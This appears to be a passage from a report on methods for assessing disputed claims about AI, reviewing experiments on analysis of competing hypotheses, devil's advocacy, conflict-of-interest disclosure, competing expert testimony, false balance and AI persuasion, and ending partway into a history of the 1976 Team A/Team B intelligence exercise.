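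### Problems with the scoring

Ignoring the positive ratings can produce absurd results. Suppose an analyst rates five items of evidence 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B. Four items strongly support A, and only one supports B, weakly. But counting only the negative ratings, A scores −2 and B scores −1, so an analyst who follows ACH must rank B as more likely. Likelihood ratios could easily reverse that ranking. If each of the first four items were twice as likely under A as under B, and the fifth were four times as likely under B, the combined evidence would favour A by 4 to 1.

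The scoring rule may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute a universal law but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, however many white swans people have seen. But most hypotheses in intelligence are not universal. No single observation is likely to refute the claim that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, for example, so analysts have to weigh the evidence for and against it.

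Some claims about AI have the form Popper had in mind. If a lab says that nobody can get past its safeguards, one working method refutes the claim. But ACH handles even this case badly, because the lowest rating it allows is −2. In the matrix above, two more weak items against "only experts can", at −1 each, would push it below "nobody can", although the outside expert had already shown that somebody can.

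ACH also leaves out base rates, meaning how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in. If an assessor knew that experts had got past the safeguards on nine of the last ten models, that would be a very good reason to expect the same with the next one, but ACH has no step for using it.

ACH also does not define "consistent". One analyst may take it to mean that the evidence would be likely if the hypothesis were true, another that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, and a third that the two seem to go together. The third analyst could count a lab's assurance that its model is safe as strong support, even if the assurance had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

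Analysts who agree about the evidence can still reach different answers. Suppose three analysts all think that five items count mildly against A and three count more strongly against B. They all give each of the five items −1, so A scores −5. The first analyst gives each of the three items against B −2, so B scores −6 and the analyst prefers A. The second gives two of them −2 and the other −1, so B also scores −5 and the result is a tie. The third gives each of them −1, so B scores −3 and the analyst prefers B.

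### Early experiments

The first experiments gave mixed results, and most were too small to be conclusive. In 2000, the US Joint Military Intelligence College published a study by Folker, who ran two controlled experiments with analysts at military intelligence centres. According to Artner and colleagues, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other.

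Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested ACH on 24 people and measured how much confidence in an initial hypothesis affected their ratings of later evidence. ACH reduced this bias among people with no experience of intelligence work but not among experienced analysts, partly because the analysts had shown less bias to begin with. It did not seem to make people more willing to switch hypotheses. The participants were split among four conditions, so each result comes from only a few people. Some members of the comparison group also knew ACH already and may have used it.

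Kretz and colleagues studied 27 junior engineers and found that those who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not consistently do better than those who used one of two other techniques. But neither alternative was mainly a method for testing hypotheses, so the comparison is weak evidence about ACH's value for that purpose.

### The trial with British analysts

In a more informative trial, researchers randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to two groups. One group took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it for the task. The other could do the task however they liked and took the course only after the experiment.

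The task concerned a fictional region, Zuma, with four tribes. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts had to judge which tribe a captured man belonged to. They knew how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothing, were in each tribe, and which of these the man had. The researchers could therefore calculate the right probabilities, assuming that the characteristics were independent within each tribe. There was a 46% chance that the man was Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

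| Result | ACH group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Final conclusion matched the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Neither group did well. The analysts picked the right tribe about a third of the time, compared with a quarter for random guessing. The differences between the groups' average errors and totals could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the differences in using base rates and in reaching a conclusion that matched one's own working.

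Neglecting base rates mattered a great deal here. By the researchers' own figures, the 12 characteristics alone fit the Acanda and the Conda about equally well. The Conda are the better answer because there are six times as many of them, but an analyst who followed the ACH steps perfectly would have had no reason to consider that.

ACH did make analysts much better at telling which characteristics were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 in the comparison group. But among ACH users, this skill was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their probabilities. The researchers suggested that ACH's crude scoring wasted what people had learned from filling in the matrix. That cannot be the whole explanation, because only 5 of the 25 ACH users followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Most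 counted evidence on both sides, as the comparison group did. The five-point scale may have hurt accuracy more, because converting exact percentages into a few coarse ratings left 20 of the 25 with ties between tribes.

Dhami and colleagues found that 20 of the 25 people in the comparison group rearranged the data unprompted. Sixteen of these drew a matrix, and 14 of those matrices had the standard ACH layout. The group had also been told to consider every hypothesis, identify the most useful evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. The trial therefore compared a course in ACH with a few sensible instructions, not with intuition alone, and the comparison group did at least as well.

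The trial had only 25 analysts in each group, too few to establish that ACH makes people less accurate. ACH's effect on average error plausibly lies between a 2-point reduction and an 11-point increase, so a large benefit on this kind of task is unlikely.

The task also left out some of the work Heuer designed ACH for. The analysts were given all four hypotheses, so nobody could gain by thinking of one that others had missed. The captured man had taken a truth serum, so they didn't have to consider whether he was lying or leaving things out, which are the main worries with testimony from a lab. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messier one. They may be right, but a method for keeping track of a lot of conflicting evidence might be least useful when all the evidence fits on two pages.

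### Later tests

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used a more realistic task, in which 227 Canadian graduates played analysts helping police to deal with gangs. In each of six cases, participants judged two hypotheses about a suspect from a criminal record and the claims of two informants, who varied in reliability. The evidence contained words such as "likely" instead of numbers. Participants first said what probabilities these words meant to them, and the researchers then checked whether their judgements followed from their own figures.

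ACH gave no advantage on these checks. People in both groups changed their minds too little in response to evidence, gave inconsistent answers to cases with the same structure, and assigned the two hypotheses probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Those who used ACH also tended to treat a claim with a 50% chance of being true as support for whichever hypothesis it mentioned, although such a claim favours neither. An assessor could make the same mistake with an anonymous rumour that a lab had hidden a test result. Because the cases had no single right answer, the experiment measured whether people's judgements were coherent, not whether they were accurate.

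Karvetski and Mandel also describe two other experiments. In one, Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. In the other, by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, mock analysts gave less coherent probabilities after using ACH than before. The analysts also treated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see. This error could be serious in a dispute about AI, where a blog post, a press interview and testimony to a legislature may all describe the same test.

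Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case in which a suspect appeared to be guilty, and let them choose what further evidence to collect. One group learned analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and the other received only information about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly asked questions that could clear the suspect, and both thought guilt less likely once they had the answers. The groups did not differ in how likely they thought guilt was, and only about a third of the ACH group reported using the ACH matrix. Since both groups received some help, the experiment could not show whether either kind was better than none.

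The layout of the matrix may also matter. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, by Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), reports an experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university. Some saw the evidence in a standard ACH matrix, some in a matrix with the hypotheses as rows and the evidence as columns, and some in paragraphs. People who saw the hypotheses as rows were significantly less likely to choose the answer that comes from counting only supporting evidence, which most people with the standard matrix chose. Swapping the rows and columns takes no extra work, so an assessor could reasonably try it, although only one experiment supports the benefit.

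The same researchers gave standard matrices to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About two thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19% counted only supporting evidence and 15% counted only opposing evidence, so confirmation bias was not typical of this group. Of the people who weighed both sides, 98% changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who counted just the opposing evidence, as ACH prescribes, did the same, but there were only nine of them.

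A more flexible technique, TRACE, had better results in an online experiment reported in 2021. TRACE supports people's reasoning without forcing them through a set sequence of steps, and its users reasoned better than people who worked unaided and people who followed a fixed sequence. The experiment measured the quality of their reasoning, and a well-argued answer can still be wrong. It also did not test ACH itself, since it involved no matrix and let supporting evidence count.

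A 2024 critical review covered seven articles describing six experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The reviewers concluded that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit for the quality of judgement and may even harm it, though some of its parts might help. They advised intelligence organisations not to make the technique or training in it compulsory. One of the reviewers had helped to run several of the experiments, so the review was not fully independent. But Whitesmith and Maegherman's team, who worked separately from that reviewer, did not find the promised benefit either.

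Language models can now apply the techniques too. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases from fields including biomedicine, finance and accident investigation, with the experts' conclusions removed. The models had to propose explanations worth investigating, with and without a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts on a sample of 1,500 comparisons.

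Access to the techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, on a scale where about 360 points separated the best model from the worst. Across all 15 models, there was almost no relation between a model's strength and the effect, although the weakest model gained the most and one of the strongest lost the most. The models chose which techniques to use, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of ACH. An assessor who wanted a language model to apply a structured technique would have to test that model with and without the technique.

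### Correcting and averaging probabilities

In the British trial, correcting the analysts' probabilities with simple arithmetic afterwards improved accuracy much more than ACH did. Each analyst's four probabilities usually added up to far more than 100%, so the researchers replaced them with the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, and taking 5 points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This correction cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total, which is even simpler, cut it to 13. Correction also removed almost all of the difference between the two groups, so the apparent harm from ACH came mainly from inflated totals.

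Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 9 points, 61% below its starting level. Averaging the probabilities of only two or three analysts gave most of the benefit.

These gains are less impressive than they sound. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe a 25% chance would have had an error of 13.5 points, slightly lower than the typical analyst's error after the researchers' main correction. Repeating the tribes' shares of the population would have given an error of 9.5 points, almost matching the average of all 50 analysts' answers. Much of the improvement therefore came from pulling extreme answers towards the middle, and averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts' answers contained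 some useful information.

An assessor can use both methods with little effort by asking several experts for probabilities on a set of hypotheses that covers every possibility, checking that each expert's probabilities add up to 100%, and then averaging them. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts did not help in this trial, although it has improved forecasts about sport, economics and elections. Averaging does little to correct errors that all the experts share, such as those from relying on the same misleading summary from a lab.

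### The case for the techniques

Heuer argued in 2009 that accuracy was a poor test of a structured technique, because intelligence judgements are uncertain and circumstances change. He thought researchers should examine the quality of the analysis instead. Artner and colleagues took a similar approach in a pilot review of 63 finished reports from US intelligence bodies, 18 of which showed signs of a structured technique. Those 18 generally considered a broader range of outcomes than the rest. Many of the others assumed that current trends would continue, and one relied on a questionable assumption that the reviewers thought should have been examined explicitly.

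This is modest evidence that the techniques help. The reviewers judged the reports by the agencies' own standards for good analysis and did not check whether the predictions came true. The reports also covered different subjects, and analysts who chose to use a technique may have been more thorough anyway. More than half of the 18 used alternative scenarios and none visibly used ACH, so the findings are more relevant to forecasts about AI than to disputes over what a current model can do.

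Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, was more favourable to ACH. It reviewed a large body of research on 12 techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Critics replied that the studies of ACH were too small and too poorly controlled to justify his conclusion about it. The review also came before the British trial and the larger experiments that followed. Coulthart also found that weighting evidence appeared to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which counts against ACH's central rule. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported that finding.

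Coulthart also surveyed 80 analysts at a US intelligence agency, and one in three said they never used the techniques. He found no significant relation between time pressure and use, although analysts often complain that the techniques take too long. Analysts who had received training or thought the techniques valuable were more likely to use them. Telling staff to use a technique may therefore achieve little if they doubt that it works.

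A written matrix does record which hypotheses an analyst considered and how the analyst rated each item of evidence, so readers can say exactly where they disagree. This would help a public assessor, whom labs and critics may both accuse of bias. The record is less useful if it does not show how the analyst actually reached the conclusion, and in the British trial 9 of the 25 ACH users drew conclusions that did not match their own matrices. But the researchers could spot these mismatches only because the analysts had written down their working. An assessor could require staff to explain any mismatch.

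Heuer also thought that a matrix could help a group find exactly where its members disagreed. An assessor could have a lab and a critic fill in the same matrix separately, then question them about the rows where their ratings differ most. Researchers have barely tested whether ACH helps groups. Convertino and colleagues (2008) had nine groups of three students use a collaborative version of it. Confirmation bias persisted in all the groups and was stronger where the members had started with similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the experiment could not show whether the method reduced the bias.

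## Experiments on dissent, conflicts of interest and two-sided presentation

An assessor can also test its reasoning by holding a hearing where people who disagree argue their positions. Researchers have run experiments on several parts of such a hearing, including dissent, advice from people with something to gain, and testimony from opposing experts. Hearing both sides tends to help most when witnesses must explain their reasons or expect someone to check what they say.

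### Assigned and sincere dissent

Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view, whatever that person believes. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier research and found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). In dialectical inquiry, a related technique, one side proposes a plan and the other builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, groups using either technique did better than groups that relied on an expert's advice without any built-in conflict.

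*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. Most of the experiments used students, and most of the field studies followed practising managers. A government panel is more like the managers, but a case study can rarely show what the same people would have decided without the technique.

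The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether it matters if dissenters believe what they say. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants considered a compensation case and learned that two other people shared their view that the award should be low. In some groups, a third person argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical because the researchers had written them in advance.

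Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view instead of exploring new views. In a second experiment, published in 2001, the researchers varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion and judged the participants' solutions. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than devil's advocacy, whether the advocate really agreed with the assigned position, disagreed with it or didn't say.

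Nemeth's explanation, in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. Sincere objections also provide evidence that assigned ones lack. A competent engineer's objection to a lab's safety claims is some reason to doubt them, because the engineer would have been less likely to object if the claims were sound. A devil's advocate would object either way, so an assessor can learn only from the content of the argument.

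Groups whose members really disagree also search for information more fairly. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others one member preferred a different one. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from mainly seeking information that supported their favourite option.

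A later experiment found that real disagreement can help even when every group member starts out wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member knew different facts, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. Groups that started out agreeing on a worse candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that started out disagreeing did better, even if no member had initially preferred the best candidate, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. They did better still if one member had initially preferred the best candidate.

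These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Schwenk compared devil's advocacy with no devil's advocacy, while Nemeth compared it with sincere dissent, and a devil's advocate can be better than none but worse than a sincere dissenter. The experiments also measured different outcomes. Nemeth's participants produced more ideas after sincere dissent, but this does not prove they would have judged more accurately. The hiring task had a right answer, but the researchers designed it so that groups needed to share what they knew.

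Outside the laboratory, teams with more conflict over their work tended to perform worse, according to De Dreu and Weingart's analysis of many studies. Some of those teams may have argued because they were already failing, so the correlation does not prove that disagreement caused the poor performance. But it is a reason not to assume that more argument is always better.

For most disputes about AI, an assessor can find competent people who sincerely disagree, and should prefer them to devil's advocates. A devil's advocate is still useful if every member of a panel shares a view and the assessor can't find anyone suitable who opposes it. Sincere dissenters can still have conflicts of interest, however. The dissenters in these experiments had no money or career at stake, unlike many witnesses from labs and campaign groups.

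### Declaring a conflict of interest

Governments often ask witnesses to declare their interests, hoping that listeners will discount what they say by the right amount. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more if they guessed its value accurately. Advisers, who could examine the jars more closely, suggested a value to them. The researchers paid some advisers when the estimators were accurate and others when the estimators guessed high. They told only some of the estimators about the second arrangement.

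| What the advisers were paid for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, without disclosure | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, with disclosure | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made estimators more suspicious, but it also made advisers exaggerate more. The average advice rose by about $4, while estimators subtracted only about $3 more from it. Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest therefore gave estimates closer to what the advisers wanted than those who did not.

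Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may expect people to discount their advice and exaggerate to compensate, or they may feel morally permitted to exaggerate because people have been warned. The researchers also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it directly beside unbiased advice. An assessor could therefore set a lab's estimate next to one from a state testing institute, instead of only printing the lab's financial interests above its evidence.

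Other laboratory experiments have produced results more favorable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge this conflict and note that some results suggest feedback, sanctions and social norms can reduce the harm. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. This objection is reasonable, though Cain led the 2005 study and has some stake in its conclusion.

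Disclosure is likely to work better for a testing institute that deals with the same lab for years than for a legislature that hears a witness once. The institute can compare the lab's statements with later results, and the lab has a reputation to lose. A witness who appears once and faces no later check is in much the same position as the advisers in the coin experiment.

Declaring an interest can put pressure on the listener. After a doctor discloses a payment, a patient may worry that refusing to join a drug trial will look like an accusation of corruption. Officials who meet the same lab staff every week could feel a similar awkwardness. Having someone who does not attend the meetings judge the written evidence would reduce that awkwardness.

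### Competing experts before lay judges

The theory of competing advocates suggests that opposed experts can reveal the truth if they can prove what they know. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested what happens when the experts can lie. They gave 324 students maths problems with two possible answers, paying them 50 cents for each right answer and charging 50 cents for each wrong one. For each problem, two participants acted as experts and saw the correct answer. One expert earned money when the listeners were right, and the other when the listeners were wrong. The listeners knew this but not which expert was which.

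The researchers then added penalties for lying, checks on the experts' statements, or a debate in which each expert could give reasons up to three times. In the checks, the experimenter replaced false statements with true ones before the listeners heard them. The table shows, in percentage points, how the experts' honesty differed from that of experts who faced no such rules, and how the listeners' accuracy differed from that of people who worked alone.

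| Condition | Change in chance that experts told the truth | Change in chance that listeners were right |
|---|---|---|
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 | +56 |
| $1 penalty for lying | +41 | +51 |
| 50% chance of a check | No clear change | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check, with a $1 penalty if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Free exchange of reasons | No clear change | +44 |

Competition without any of these additions was much less useful. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that it helped listeners, but the benefit came mainly from cases in which both experts told the truth. When at least one expert did not, listeners were about 14 percentage points more likely to be right than people working alone, but this difference could be due to chance, and they earned no more money.

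When the two experts agreed, listeners seem to have trusted them. This was a good rule, because both experts lied about the same problem only twice. An assessor could similarly start with the facts that a lab and its critics both accept. The rule would fail if both sides wanted the assessor to make the same mistake.

The $1 fine worked surprisingly well, given that an expert who fooled all 11 listeners could earn $5.50 and would still have made a profit after paying it. In debates, by contrast, the expert who wanted listeners to fail lied every time, but listeners could often tell whose reasons were better. A hearing should therefore let witnesses answer each other's reasons, not just state their conclusions in turn.

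This advice is less reliable when the subject is hard. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) compared listeners who had scored above and below the median on a standard maths test. When the experts competed without penalties, checks or debate, the stronger group earned 19 cents per problem and the weaker group 7 cents, compared with 16 and 9 cents when working alone. Penalties, checks and debate each removed any statistically clear gap between the groups, but after a debate people still did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones.

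Disputes about AI are harder to settle than these problems, which participants had one minute to solve. In real courts, opposing testimony and cross-examination only sometimes help jurors notice flaws in scientific evidence, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Jurors may instead become sceptical of every expert, including the one who is right. Officials who hear a lab and a critic contradict each other could similarly conclude that nobody knows the answer, even if one has much better evidence.

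An assessor can copy the penalties and checks more easily for some claims than for others. If a lab says that its model failed a test, a state institute can repeat it, and the government can fine the lab for a false statement. Penalties are poorly suited to forecasts, because fining sincere forecasters for being wrong would mostly discourage them from testifying.

### What equal time does to belief

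Concern about false balance grew out of studies of climate journalism. In 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming from leading US newspapers. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation alone explained it, even though most climate scientists already accepted the human contribution.

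Later experiments tested whether such coverage misleads people. A study announced by Northwestern University (2022) found that it can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change. This held whatever the source of the contrarian view (Northwestern University, *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*), but a statement emphasising the consensus reduced the weight participants gave to that view.

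Even exact figures may not fully correct the impression. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed 393 people what percentage of a panel of economists agreed or disagreed with a statement. The panel split 93% to 2% on a question about carbon taxes and 38% to 36% on one about the minimum wage, with the share who agreed given first. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a comment from one economist on each side.

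On the questions where economists mostly agreed, the comments made people think there was less agreement, and people who read them were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference to perceived agreement on the questions where economists were divided. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no clear difference to perceived agreement.

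Koehler found a similar but small effect with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked each film and then estimated its average score out of 100. Also showing them the most positive and most negative comments lowered their estimates for widely praised films by about 2 to 5 points. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each comment, which suggests that it may grow as people pay more attention to each one. A hearing would draw much more attention to individual opinions than a short written quotation would.

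The evidence is mixed. Koehler describes several experiments in which balanced articles about vaccines and autism led readers to overestimate how much experts disagreed. But in another study, adding a comment from a dissenting scientist had no reliable effect, and in yet another, conflicting articles increased uncertainty about one subject and reduced it about another. Koehler measured what people thought experts believed, not whether people changed their own minds.

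These experiments also rely on the assumptions that researchers know what most experts think and that the majority view is a good guide to the truth. Neither assumption is safe for severe AI risk. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Leaving out the less worried researchers would be as misleading as giving a tiny minority half the time in a debate about climate change.

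Experts on AI risk don't divide neatly into two sides. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% is closer to one who says 10% than to one who says 90%, but a hearing with one "worried" and one "unworried" witness could hide this. An assessor would do better to publish the whole range of estimates and explain how it chose the experts.

Experts may disagree much less on narrower questions, such as whether a particular model can find software vulnerabilities. The assessor should therefore judge the balance of evidence separately for each claim. The number of experts on each side is only a rough guide to that balance, since many of them may rely on the same test.

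False balance is mainly a danger in what an assessor publishes. While a panel is deliberating, a dissenter can improve its thinking even if the dissenter is wrong. The assessor can therefore give a dissenter a prominent place on the panel without giving the dissenter's view half of the final report.

### AI persuasion and hearings

Labs and critics can now use AI to argue for them, and it is more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change British people's views on policy questions through text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the questions, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.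 They moved opinion by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, while AI moved it by about 13.

AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it can produce much more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

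The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. A party could therefore gain by adding weak or false claims faster than officials can check them.

An oral hearing may offer some protection, because witnesses speak at human speed, which should remove much of AI's advantage. Witnesses can prepare with AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that coaching debaters with it did not significantly improve their persuasiveness. This case for oral hearings is inferred from text conversations, and nobody in the experiment testified aloud or faced a panel of specialists. AI still had an advantage with people who knew more about the question, though a slightly smaller one.

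Written submissions are more exposed because they usually let a party say much more. Long documents could overwhelm officials even without the back-and-forth of a conversation. An assessor could limit the length of submissions, require a source for each factual claim, check a random sample of the claims and penalise false statements. The experiment supports the length limit most directly, although it tested short replies rather than formal submissions.

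When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An assessor with enough time could have its members record their judgements after a hearing and review them some months later, before publishing. This would not help with decisions that must be made within days.

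AI could give small organisations skilled advocacy that previously only large companies could afford. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI developers could influence disputes by choosing which positions their models will argue for. An assessor that uses AI to summarise evidence about a lab should therefore not rely only on that lab's own model.

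## The 1976 Team A and Team B exercise

In 1976, the US government showed outside critics its secret evidence about Soviet nuclear forces and asked whether they could defend a conclusion different from that of its own analysts. This method, called competitive analysis, involves giving separate teams the same question and data and comparing their answers. The 1976 exercise is probably the best-documented case, because the letters that set it up, the minutes of the critics' meetings and their main report are now public. The critics were experts with sincere views and full access to the data, which are roughly the conditions that theory and laboratory experiments support. The exchange still went badly on the broadest question, Soviet intentions, where most of the critics' warnings turned out to be wrong.

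### Why the advisory board wanted a second opinion

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint forecast by the US intelligence agencies. In the 1970s, the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, issued these estimates to the president. The intelligence branches of the State Department and the armed services took part, and any of them could add a dissent. An annual estimate, NIE 11-3/8, covered Soviet forces for intercontinental nuclear war over roughly the next decade. Senator Gary Hart wrote in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) that this estimate could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending.

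Some earlier forecasts had been far too high and others far too low. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the agencies' forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers with the number the Soviet Union later had.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
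| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

In the 1950s, estimators had little information and leaned towards the worst case. After satellite photographs exposed that mistake in 1961, they erred in the opposite direction by assuming that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. For several years they did not expect the Soviet Union to match the US total. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter attack and had chosen to build more than 1,000 missiles.

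The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller, thought the estimates were still too mild. On August 8, 1975, its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, gave President Gerald Ford a letter that called the previous year's estimate "seriously misleading" and complacent (Anderson, 1975, *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr*). The agencies had written that Soviet leaders were extremely unlikely to think, within ten years, that they could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Anderson replied that the evidence was too thin for such confidence about how accurate Soviet missiles were, whether the Soviet Union could find US submarines, and whether it could stop low-flying bombers. He said the estimators had averaged the best and worst cases for missile accuracy when the data could support either.

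Much of this was a complaint about overconfidence, which does not imply that the threat was larger than the agencies thought. Anderson suggested that the agencies make their best case that the country faced a serious problem and also their best case that it did not, which fitted the complaint well. But he gave the highest priority to separate and competitive analyses of the most important questions, and the government tried that suggestion instead.

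William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted. In *Possible Revisions in the NIE Process* (1975), he told Ford that the estimates already used all the government's information and the views of outside experts, and that he could not see how a temporary group would be more thorough. Such a group could describe alarming things the Soviet Union might do, he argued, but intelligence officers also had to say how likely those things were. The heads of the agencies had just spent a day in adversarial debate on seven critical questions, including missile accuracy. Colby suggested that the board read the resulting 1975 estimate before deciding what to do. The CIA's briefing notes for the board, *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975), described the estimate's judgements as little changed but its outlook as more pessimistic.

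Colby was right about likelihoods, which the objectives panel later neglected. The agency heads unanimously endorsed his letter, but the estimates were their own work, so their agreement was weak evidence that no outside review was needed.

The board found weaknesses in the 1975 estimate too and repeated its proposal in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed. When George Carver, one of his deputies, asked for permission to send the board a draft of the ground rules, Bush wrote on the request, "let her fly!! OK". The 1975 proposal had covered two technical questions, submarine detection and missile accuracy. By this point the plan had dropped submarine detection and added defence against low-flying aircraft and the question of what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve.

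### How the exercise worked

Cherne set out twelve ground rules in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*. The agencies, as Team A, would write their annual estimate as usual. Three B teams, one for each question, would work independently with the same information and deadline. Their members could come from inside or outside government but could not be working on the agencies' estimate.

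The teams would then exchange drafts and meet. Cherne stressed that they should not look for a compromise. The purpose was to make each side defend its evidence to people who understood the technical details equally well. Both sides could then revise their drafts and comment in writing on each other's. After the agency heads discussed everything, Bush would issue the official estimate. A separate volume would give selected officials the B teams' reports, Team A's analyses of the same questions and both sides' comments. Finally, a panel of senior readers would review the experiment.

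Much of this was sensible, since the critics could see everything Team A could and readers would get two arguments instead of one averaged view. But the rules required only that Team B's members have expertise and security clearances, not that they hold a range of views. The advisory board had complained about the estimates, and one of its committees helped Bush choose the people who would review them. Neither side had to give probabilities or list observations that would count against its view, which made the results hard to score later.

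Historians who write about "Team B" usually mean the panel on Soviet objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its other members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired army general; Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official; and Paul Wolfowitz of the US arms control agency. The introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the organisers "deliberately selected" people known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The panel's task was to see whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies' estimates suggested.

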